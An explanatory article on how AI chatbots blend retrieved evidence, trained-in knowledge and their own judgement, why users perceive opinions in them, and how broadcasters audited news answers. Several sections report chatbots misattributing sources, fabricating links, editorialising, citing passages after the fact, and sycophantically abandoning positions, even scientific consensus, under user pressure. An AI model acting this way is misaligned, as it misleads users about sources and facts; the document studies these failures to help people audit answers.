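# How Users Interpret Opinions and Retrieved Evidence in Chatbot Answers

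## How a chatbot puts an answer together

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what its user types or says. The ones most people use today, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models and can search the web before they reply. Their answers often mix three kinds of material. Retrieved evidence comes from pages that the system fetched a few seconds earlier. Trained-in knowledge is what the model can state without looking anything up. The third kind is the model's own judgement about what matters, which source deserves more weight and how sure to sound. A text that combines these is a blended answer, and the boundaries between them are seldom visible.

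### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. This procedure is the same for facts and matters of taste. Nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while it spreads over several names after "The most beautiful city in France is", but the software still picks one.

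The probabilities come from training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text (books, websites, code, forum threads) and adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in that text. They look for the parameters θ that maximize the sum of log p_θ(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where wₜ is the token at position t.

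In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a prompt as a condition and the reply as a sample of the text likely to follow it. A fitted model treats similar contexts alike. This smoothing lets it reply sensibly to questions worded in new ways, but also contributes to the loss of detail. In Shalizi's example, someone who has a chatbot write a job application draws on hundreds or thousands of earlier letters without learning who wrote them. People with the right access to a model can trace some of this influence to particular documents, but ordinary users lack that access.

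At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further, first on example conversations with helpful replies. Then people compare pairs of replies, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Shalizi notes that its target is, to some extent, a different distribution from that of the training text. Companies also reward other qualities directly. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes how training for AI Mode, a conversational form of the company's search engine, rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and supported by the material the model received.

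### From question to cited answer

When a chatbot searches, the system retrieves passages and adds them to the context window, the text the model uses to predict the next token. The model then writes its answer token by token, as it would without a search, and its parameters don't change. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

The first step is determining whether to search the web. In current assistants, this usually depends on whether the model outputs a search request, which the surrounding software then carries out. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the triggers for a search by Claude include recent events, prices, facts about people or companies that may have changed, and explicit requests to search. Claude answers directly when the question concerns established facts, basic science or text already in the conversation. Google's AI Overviews,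 the summaries above its search results, do not always appear either. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to Google and found that 57.8% produced an overview, ranging from 84% for business to 32% for travel and technology. A user whose question appears to have a settled answer may therefore get a response based entirely on the model's training, written in much the same style as one with links under it.

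The chatbot then writes search queries, which rarely repeat the user's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting some results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which narrows the search to a single drug candidate. It can also use saved memories and location, so that a vegan in San Francisco who asks about nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. Google's version, called query fan-out, turns "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into several simultaneous searches, including one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. Leaving out either search would change which pages are found, before anyone evaluates the sources.

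The model receives search results as passages with titles and web addresses. With a reasoning model, OpenAI's search tool can also open a page, look for a phrase in it, and search again. Anthropic estimates that a single-fact question takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Much of this material is left out before the model writes its answer. In newer versions of Claude's tool, the model writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter the context window, and developers who use OpenAI's tool can set how much search text the model receives. The answer also doesn't cite every page that remains. OpenAI gives developers a list of all the addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

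The model then writes the answer. Anthropic publishes an annotated example about the birth of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The answer opens with "Based on the search results", which has no citation, and then says he was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia and a snippet of the cited text. Snippets are limited to 150 characters, and this one ends before mentioning Petoskey, so a reader who checks only the snippet can confirm the date but not the place.

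### Where a citation comes from

A citation can guide what a chatbot writes or be added afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compare the two designs. In generation-time citation, the model produces the answer and its citations in one pass. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the answer first, and the system then adds or verifies citations. Their tests showed a trade-off between coverage and correctness of citations, and retrieval mattered most under either design. *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a single-pass method, reports that the single pass is efficient but depends on how well the model follows a citation format, and that tracing sources afterwards from signals inside the model gives finer detail but needs more computation.

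Google's systems retrieve pages and generate a response from them. Google's *AI features and your website* also describes models that identify more supporting pages while the response is being generated, which lets Google display a wider set of links. A link found this way may well confirm a sentence that came from somewhere else.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge point out that a citation implies both that the page supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the page. Even in a single pass, a page can support a sentence that didn't come from it. Jonas Wallat and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), use the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model comes up with an answer regardless of the documents and then finds one that fits. They planted statements from the model's earlier answers in random documents, and the model cited those documents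 in 116 of 936 cases.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model and added a control that the original lacked. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context window. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the passage containing the planted words, compared with about 3% on a set drawn from other web text. Khan and Bhuyan concede that these citations could be defended, because the model had been told to answer from the passages and the cited passages did contain the planted words.

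Nelson Liu, who audited four AI search engines in 2023, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that it was unclear how often such systems rely directly on what they retrieve. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared and asking the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the true value has used knowledge from its training. Six small open models relied on training for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide. The four largest attached citations to at least 89% of the claims that came from training, about as often as to the other claims.

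These rates may not generalize. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, and neither of the 2026 papers tested the large assistants that most people use. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, at 14 billion parameters, also gave a more useful kind of answer in about a quarter of cases. It reported the date in the passage, gave the date from its training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong, so a reader could tell the two sources apart.

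### Judgement in an answer where every fact has a source

Even when every fact in an answer has a source and every citation is accurate, a person or a system has still chosen among the sources, given some more space than others, and worded the result. Huang and colleagues measured all three by comparing GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with and without search, and by comparing both versions with Google's overviews and its ordinary search results.

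Social media and forums made up 13.4% of Google's ordinary results but 0.1% of what GPT-4o-mini cited. To estimate how much weight each source carried, the researchers split each answer into single factual statements and had another model estimate how far each cited page supported them. In Google's overviews, social-media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them, while Wikipedia scored about 5 points above it. A Reddit link under an overview is therefore weak evidence that the text includes much of what Reddit users wrote.

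GPT-4o-mini also used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched than when it did not. Words of certainty became rarer too, but by less. Google's overviews had 60% fewer tentative words than GPT-4o-mini without search, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of searching because it is between two different models. Part of the drop in tentative words is surely justified, since an answer based on a retrieved page needs less hedging than one based on memory. But Huang and colleagues argue that the summaries sound more certain than their sources warrant. Their data suggest this but don't settle it, because the researchers did not compare the hedging in each summary with the hedging in the pages it cites.

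Even a chatbot designed to be neutral needs some rule for weighting sources, and choosing that rule takes judgement. Google designed AI Mode to avoid taking a position on disputed topics, but warns that when most of the web leans one way, the responses may too. Following the majority of pages is one rule for weighting them, and a medical librarian would use a different one.

### What a list of pages keeps in view

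A ranked list of links also reflects judgement, since a search company designed the system that orders the pages. But each result keeps its own title and site, often with a date and a line or two of its own text, and if two results contradict each other, both appear on the screen. Google still offers the plain list through its Web filter, which Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* recommends to people who want only links.

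Take an invented example. A man of fifty asks whether magnesium tablets would help him sleep, and the search brings back three pages, none of them real:

- A 2025 review by university researchers pools five small trials in people over 65. Those who took magnesium fell asleep about ten minutes sooner, and the reviewers rate the evidence as weak.
- A national health service, on a page it last revised in 2018, advises against magnesium for sleep problems and warns people with kidney disease not to take it.
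- A dietitian, writing in 2026 on the website of a company that sells magnesium, calls a nightly tablet effective, and safe for most adults.

The chatbot replies: "Magnesium may modestly improve sleep for some people and is safe for most adults, though you should check with a doctor if you have kidney problems." Three links follow. Every part of the sentence has some page behind it, and this is what the man can no longer see:

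- The health service advised against the tablets. All that remains of its page is the remark about kidneys, and a warning not to take them has become a suggestion to ask.
- The trials were in people at least fifteen years older than he is.
- "Modestly" stands for ten minutes, on evidence that the reviewers themselves call weak.
- The assurance of safety comes from a company with tablets to sell.
- The health service wrote its advice seven years before the review came out, and might or might not repeat it today.
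- The sources disagree about whether magnesium works. "For some people" turns that into a difference between sleepers.

The same pages would also support a different sentence: "The national health service advises against magnesium for sleep, and the trials in its favour are small and weak." The chatbot could honestly cite its sources for either sentence, but whether the man bought the tablets would probably depend on which one he read.

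Users can open the links in a chatbot's answer, but few do. In a Pew Research Center study from July 2025, which Huang and colleagues cite, Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source inside it in 1% of visits, and they clicked on ordinary results about half as often as users who saw no summary. These clicks record behaviour but don't show what the users believed. Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a user believes the system or a particular answer, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer or acting on it. Someone who buys magnesium on a chatbot's advice has relied on the chatbot even if he half doubted it.

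## Why a chatbot seems to have opinions

Suppose the man with the magnesium question writes back, "What do you think? Should I try it?" The chatbot answers, "I'd give it a month and see how you sleep." This reads like a person's advice. It has a speaker, a recommendation and an easy tone, and it no longer mentions the health service, the reviewers or the company selling tablets. Part of the impression comes from the man himself, and the rest comes from the chat format, the model's training and the way companies present the product. He would get this impression whether or not the chatbot held an opinion about magnesium. Researchers disagree about whether it could hold one.

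### People respond socially to machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. When one user typed that her boyfriend called her depressed, the program printed that it was sorry to hear that. ELIZA had no knowledge of depression or of anything else, yet many users credited it with understanding and concern, even when they knew how simple it was. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief contact with it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers call this tendency to see understanding in a program's output the ELIZA effect.

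"Delusional" may be too strong a word. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, because they wanted to keep feeling that it could respond to them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has criticised her father's story about his secretary, who seemed to take the program seriously. She thinks the secretary needed a way to express her feelings, and that he mistook this for stupidity. Either way, the users supplied much of what they found in the conversation.

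In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested the same tendency in experiments. People did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. They rated a tutoring program with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as better on technical subjects. The same people agreed that computers aren't human and that nobody should treat them as human. Nass and Youngme Moon concluded in 2000 that the behaviour was mindless. They argued that words on a screen and a machine that takes turns trigger habits learned with other people, which users follow without asking whether they fit. This line of research is called "computers are social actors".

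The effect can change over time. When researchers repeated some of the early experiments about thirty years later, people no longer treated desktop computers this way. They may have lost the habit as computers became familiar, but a chatbot gives far more social cues than a desktop computer of the 1990s did.

Work in this tradition also suggests that people respond socially to a machine when they see it as the source of a message, and less, or not at all, when they see it as a channel for someone else's. A page of search results looks like a channel because every line names another site. When a chatbot blends retrieved material into one answer, the chatbot appears to be the only source.

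### The word "I"

Chat software marks each turn in a conversation as the user's or the assistant's, and has the model continue the text from the start of the assistant's turn. In the human writing that the model learned from, people often answer "What do you think?" with "I think" or "I'd say", so the model is likely to produce those words too. It would do so in a conversation about cheese whether or not anything inside it amounted to a preference among cheeses.

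*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike behaviours in conversations between simulated users and four older models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o used first-person pronouns far more often than it showed other signs of personhood, so the researchers plotted the pronouns separately. Apart from these pronouns, its most common humanlike behaviours were those that build a relationship with the user, followed by references to internal states. This order held whichever personality the simulated user had.

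Users prompt some of the language that makes a chatbot seem to have opinions. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) labelled each message in a conversation by whether its writer treated the user or the assistant as having mental states such as wanting, feeling or judging. "What do you think?" counts because it treats the assistant as able to judge. About 34% of user messages attributed a mind to the assistant. After such a message, the assistant was 10.9 percentage points more likely to present itself as having a mind. The influence from assistant to user was only 2.1 points. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference arises because a request for a view invites a first-person reply.

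Language models, not people, played the users in all 23,400 of these conversations, following short descriptions such as "You are outgoing and talkative". The share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, so the 34% is a poor guide to what people do. The effects of particular descriptions are more useful, as candidates for testing on people. Describing the user as anxious about closeness raised attribution by 13.4 points on average, and describing the user as in need of company raised it by 10.2. Each increase appeared with three of the four models that played users.

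When the researchers told the assistant to put the user's comfort first and go along with whatever the user said, it presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often, but the simulated users hardly reacted. This result needs particular caution because real users might react more. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users.

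### Training a character

A model trained only to continue text can write as a tabloid columnist or a monk. The further training that makes it an assistant narrows this range. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises one account of how this happens, in which the first stage of training teaches a model many characters, or personas, and the later stages select and refine one of them, the Assistant, with goals, beliefs and values suited to answering questions. Human raters reward replies that fit the character, and companies add rules about when it may state a view. People who use the chatbot every day meet the same patience, hedges and sense of what is reasonable. They would call these traits a personality in a colleague and expect the colleague to have opinions too.

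Assistant training can also change what a model says about the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after assistant training with the Primals Inventory, an 18-item questionnaire that asks how far people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. Before assistant training, the model's scores were within the normal range of 5,171 adults on three of the scales and just below it on the fourth. Afterward, its scores for good, safe and alive were clearly lower.

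Eight other assistants, from six developers, also scored below the human average on all four scales. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect that a model trained to expect harm in many kinds of request comes to describe the world as more dangerous. They had only one before-and-after pair, so they can't tell which part of the training was responsible. Their human sample was also mostly American and self-selected. Still, a chatbot's gloomy remark about human nature may come more from a developer's choices than from what people wrote on the web.

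### Machine, tool or companion

Companies, journalists and teachers also tell people what sort of thing a chatbot is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how such descriptions affect people's beliefs about language models. In November 2024 they divided 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI into four groups and showed three of the groups a video of under five minutes. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All the participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities,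 such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while those for bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale. The difference remained when the researchers excluded five capacities mentioned in the companion video. The machine and tool videos did not measurably change the ratings.

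"Holding beliefs" fell into the emotional group, which even people who had watched the companion video rated about 2 out of 7 on average. So when people are asked directly on a questionnaire whether a chatbot holds beliefs, their typical answer is close to no. Nass's participants also denied that computers were like people, but still treated them socially.

Attributing more of a mind to language models was not associated with greater trust in them. The people who watched the tool video trusted the models' output most, at 4.77 out of 7, and those who watched the companion video trusted it least, at 4.31.

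To test reliance, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants in August 2025. Some watched a video first, and others watched none. Each person then answered eight hard factual questions, each with two options and an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta shown beside it. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

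People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with little difference among the four groups. They agreed 85% of the time when Theta's answer was consistent and 62% when it was inconsistent. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement with inconsistent answers was 57%. Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may therefore help them act on a contradiction they can see. It did not make them more cautious in general, and none of the videos could help with an answer that was wrong but coherent. The test was also a single session of low-stakes trivia, so the results may not apply to questions about health.

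Changing the chatbot's behaviour has a similarly limited effect on what people believe about its abilities. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), users rated a chatbot with a more humanlike design and a more sociable manner as more "humanlike", but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

Outside experiments, seeing ChatGPT as humanlike and trusting it do go together. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans about using ChatGPT and Google to search for information. All of them used Google daily; 113 also used ChatGPT daily, and 60 used it less often. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users agreed more that ChatGPT "has a personality or human-like qualities" (3.97 against 3.03) and that it is trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47). The two groups trusted Google about equally. The daily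 ChatGPT users also agreed more that they would prefer ChatGPT for being humanlike even if it sometimes gave incorrect information (3.52 against 2.72).

The survey can't show what causes what. Perceived personality may lead to trust, heavy use may lead to both, or people who already like the product may rate it well on everything. The survey also measures each attitude with a single question, and the personality question combines two ideas that a respondent might want to answer separately. The stated willingness to accept errors is less reckless than it sounds, because people who use Google every day can check what ChatGPT tells them. Yazan and colleagues suggest that some of these people value the conversation because they get their facts elsewhere.

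### The case that there is no one behind the words

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people who look for a chatbot's own views have misunderstood what kind of thing a model is. They describe large models as a way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

They compare a language model to a market price. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want into one number, and loses most of the detail. A language model condenses human writing in the same way, and can then rearrange what it has condensed. The tens of thousands of paid workers who rate replies add another layer of human judgement. People find systems this large hard to think about, so they imagine characters in their place, as storytellers always have. In this account, chatbots are "the successor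 to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". An opinion in a chatbot's answer is therefore a digest of opinions that people wrote down or rewarded, rather than the chatbot's own view.

The article contrasts models with intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged that all AI systems were very far from human abilities of this kind. That judgement is now out of date, because current assistants adjust each search to what the last one found and do much longer tasks in the same way. The comparison of models with markets and print can still hold, but the sharp distinction between a technology and an agent is harder to defend.

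The fact that a chatbot's words come from other people doesn't by itself show that the chatbot has no view of its own. Farrell (2025) jokes at the end of the acknowledgements in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a newsletter post with the same title as the article, that if large models are a mediated relationship with the knowledge of many other people, "then so too is this article". Human opinions also come largely from other people, and we still call them opinions.

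### The case for calling it a view

Lopez-Sola and colleagues define a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. They leave open whether this is belief in the full human sense. Under this definition, researchers can test whether a model has a belief by checking how well the belief predicts what the model does, instead of arguing about its inner life.

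Some results support the idea that chatbots have opinions. Eight assistants each took the Primals Inventory ten times, and each assistant's scores varied little. On a broader survey, the models agreed on about half of the positions and differed on the rest in fairly stable ways. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese models, endorsed collectivism. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested each model in 90 trials of decisions under risk, and most models' answers clustered tightly when the situation was the same.

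*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found the opposite in two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When asked five times which emoji belongs with a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers on more than half of the items, even with the randomness of word choice set low. Both were highly consistent on mathematics. But several emoji may suit the same tweet equally well, so inconsistency on this task is weak evidence about how consistently a model would answer questions about the death penalty.

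Consistent answers to a questionnaire are limited evidence that a chatbot holds an opinion, because researchers ask each question in a new conversation, with fixed options and nobody arguing back. A user may spend twenty minutes explaining why the first answer was wrong, and the chatbot may then change it.

### What happens when the user argues

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their position. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. Everyone rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers had the model do the same based on the finished conversation.

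People's ratings moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, hardly more than the 0.75 points among those who only read a statement. The model's ratings moved by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the user. In 44 of the 84 debates with the standard chatbot, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the model had moved, and in 22 mainly because the person had. On average, the model moved towards neutral without changing sides. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

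This result could support Farrell and colleagues, because the text that the model was continuing had filled up with the user's arguments. But the researchers had assigned the stance that the model gave up, so GPT-4o may instead have been returning to its usual balanced manner, which would itself be a stable disposition. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Assigning no stance gives a cleaner test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models discussed topics with one another without starting for or against anything, and each settled at a level of agreement characteristic of that model. When the researchers assigned sides, some models softened their positions, some reversed them and some kept them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Afterwards, all the models described the world as better, safer,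 more enticing and more alive than before, but their order relative to one another stayed mostly the same.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, came closest to the test that the predictive definition of belief calls for. They ran 13 assistants through five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, a wealth tax, free will and the shape of the Earth. Another language model played a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. The user kept pressing for the assistant's opinion in one version and argued without ever asking for it in the other. They counted a position as held if the assistant took the same side with all three users, or with two of them while staying neutral or declining to answer with the third. The table shows how many positions each of seven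 models held.

| Model | Held when users asked for its opinion | Held when users argued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 of 38 | 21 of 38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 23 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 1 |

When an assistant didn't hold a consistent position, the usual reason was sycophancy. It sided with users who supported a view and also with users who opposed it. Across the 13 models, the median share of topics where this happened was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. Almost every model affirmed the scientific consensus when asked, but some that had affirmed vaccine safety, human-caused climate change or evolution gave in when a user kept arguing.

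Even the steadier models are less consistent than their totals suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 held 21 positions in each version, but its classification differed between the two on 17 of the 38 topics. The simulated users also argued harder than most people do, so the test may exaggerate what happens in an ordinary chat. Most of the team works for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that makes two of the 13 models. Neither model did well, so there is little sign that the company's interest shaped the results.

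On this evidence, some of what some chatbots write can fairly be called a view. If Kimi K2 takes the same side against every opponent, we can predict what it will write to the next user by assuming it holds that position. It is misleading to call most of Llama 4 Maverick's apparent opinions views, because the best predictor of its answer is what the user believes. A user sees only their own conversation, where a position the model would defend to anybody can look the same as one that repeats the user's.

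The cultural-technology argument is compatible with chatbots having stable positions. Readers can predict a newspaper's editorial line for years, even though it comes from owners, editors and house habits and may not match what any one journalist believes. A chatbot's stable positions likewise come from the people who wrote the text it learned from, the raters who scored its replies and the company that wrote its rules. Calling these positions views helps to predict the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't mean that they are independent of those people or result from investigating the topic.

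An apparent opinion may also come from a search. When the man asks, "What do you think?", the chatbot might run a search before answering, find the dietitian's page on the website of the company that sells magnesium, and write, "I think a nightly tablet is worth trying." This reads as the chatbot's own opinion, but it would be the dietitian's judgement, repeated without naming her.

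## Telling sourced claims from the chatbot's own judgements

In 2025 Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, presented a real politician's opinion as fact, as the invented chatbot did with the dietitian's. When Czech public radio asked it what NATO does, Copilot stated that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The claim came from an interview with the politician, Alexandr Vondra, which Copilot cited. A reader who followed the link and found the claim there could easily have counted it as confirmed.

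The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public service broadcasters. Journalists checked thousands of chatbot answers about the news for the study. Its companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors they found into 38 types. These cover accuracy, quotations, context, the line between opinion and fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain), sourcing, and general faults such as an over-confident tone. Together, the types provide most of a procedure for analysing an answer part by part.

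### Auditing an answer

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be wrong while the others are right.
2. Mark each claim as a fact, a source's opinion or the chatbot's own judgement.
3. Open every citation. Note links that are dead, sit behind a paywall, or lead to a home page or a list of search results.
4. Look for the claim on the page. Record whether the page supports it fully, partly or not at all, and note who published the page and when.
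5. For each opinion, find the person who expressed it and compare that name with the one in the answer.
6. Underline value words, such as "crucial" or "flawed", and any closing verdict. Look for them in the sources, and mark whatever no source contains as the chatbot's own.
7. Reread the cited pages for anything important that the answer left out.

The one-sentence magnesium answer combined a research finding, a judgement about the size of the effect and a seller's assurance. An auditor who assessed it without splitting it into separate claims would have to pass or fail all three together.

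The marks made before opening any pages are provisional, because opinions can be worded like facts. When Radio-Canada, the French-language Canadian broadcaster, asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. The answer contains no evaluative words, but it was the White House's account of its own policy, and several economists had rejected that account.

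A page can also support a claim and still be the wrong page to rely on. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity, an AI search engine, based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each produced believable links to articles that NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, had never published, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed them.

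Checking whether an opinion is attributed to the right source differs from checking whether the evidence supports it. In May 2025, SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, was a dictator. Gemini answered that "critics, including SVT and other news sources", argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had not criticised Orbán, and called the answer "deeply troubling". Gemini's closing paragraph again included SVT among the commentators who saw him as dismantling liberal democracy, but the link beside it led to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

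Other misattributions were less obvious. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of the Los Angeles fires by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. ChatGPT attributed a quote from Ukraine's economy minister to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited had the right name. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk and a Nazi salute on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, but treated the lack of coverage as a denial and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one.

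Value words are easier to spot, at least if a reader looks for them. ChatGPT wrote that Trump often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs and cited RTBF, a Belgian broadcaster, which had used neither adjective. Closing verdicts are harder to trace because they often have no link. ChatGPT ended an answer for Radio France with a summary about "exaggerated figures" and fierce criticism of the tariffs, without citing a source. Almost all the links above it went to Radio France, so a reader could have mistaken the verdict for the broadcaster's.

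A chatbot can answer questions about the tariffs without giving Radio-Canada or RTBF grounds for complaint. Their complaints rule out repeating the official explanation as fact and having the chatbot itself call the method flawed, but it can still attribute the explanation to the White House and the objection to the economists.

Auditors can choose how strictly to apply the word "editorialising". Journalists at ARD, another German broadcaster, objected when Gemini wrote that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in global temperatures, partly because Gemini had credited the view to ARD's news programme without linking to a particular report. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected even to the phrase "positive steps" in an answer about climate change. That standard suits organisations with a duty of impartiality, but a hospital would not want its chatbot marked down for writing that it is crucial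 to keep taking insulin. Auditors should therefore agree on their standard and write it down before they start.

Omissions are the hardest problem to catch, because checking each claim in an answer covers only what the answer includes. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers appear on the cited page, but the researchers had recorded 219 events and had enough information to investigate only 29, including the 25. A reader would infer a rate of 11%, when the rate among the events investigated was 86%. In another case, Copilot used an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

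Journalists told the EBU that checking a single answer could take them several hours, so a complete audit is realistic for an evaluation team but rarely for a user. A user with ten minutes can still follow the same steps for the one or two claims that a decision depends on.

### What the journalists at 22 broadcasters found

The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025 they put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and project teams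 checked that clear evidence supported each of these ratings.

| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% | 26% to 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Quotations (1,053 answers that had any) | 12% | 2% to 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
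| Editorialising (2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content) | 6% | 2% to 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The rate for those three together was about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54% it made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, typically with a phrase such as "according to" and the broadcaster's name. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the request for the broadcaster's sources by naming the broadcaster without finding a page. If so, people who don't request a broadcaster's sources would see fewer such claims.

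Each of the four assistants had significant problems separating opinion from fact in 6% to 8% of its answers, for a total of 176 answers. The journalists found lesser problems of the same kind in another 474, which brings the share of answers with any such problem to 24%. Even with the sources open, the journalists found opinions harder to judge than facts, choosing "don't know" 123 times on this question and 41 times on factual accuracy.

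The range from 1% to 17% is not a sound basis for comparing countries. Each participant rated about 120 core answers per language, so 1% is one or two answers and 17% is about twenty. The organisers wrote shared definitions and briefed the journalists, but they accept that some newsrooms may have been stricter than others. Some languages may also have had fewer good pages for the assistants to find.

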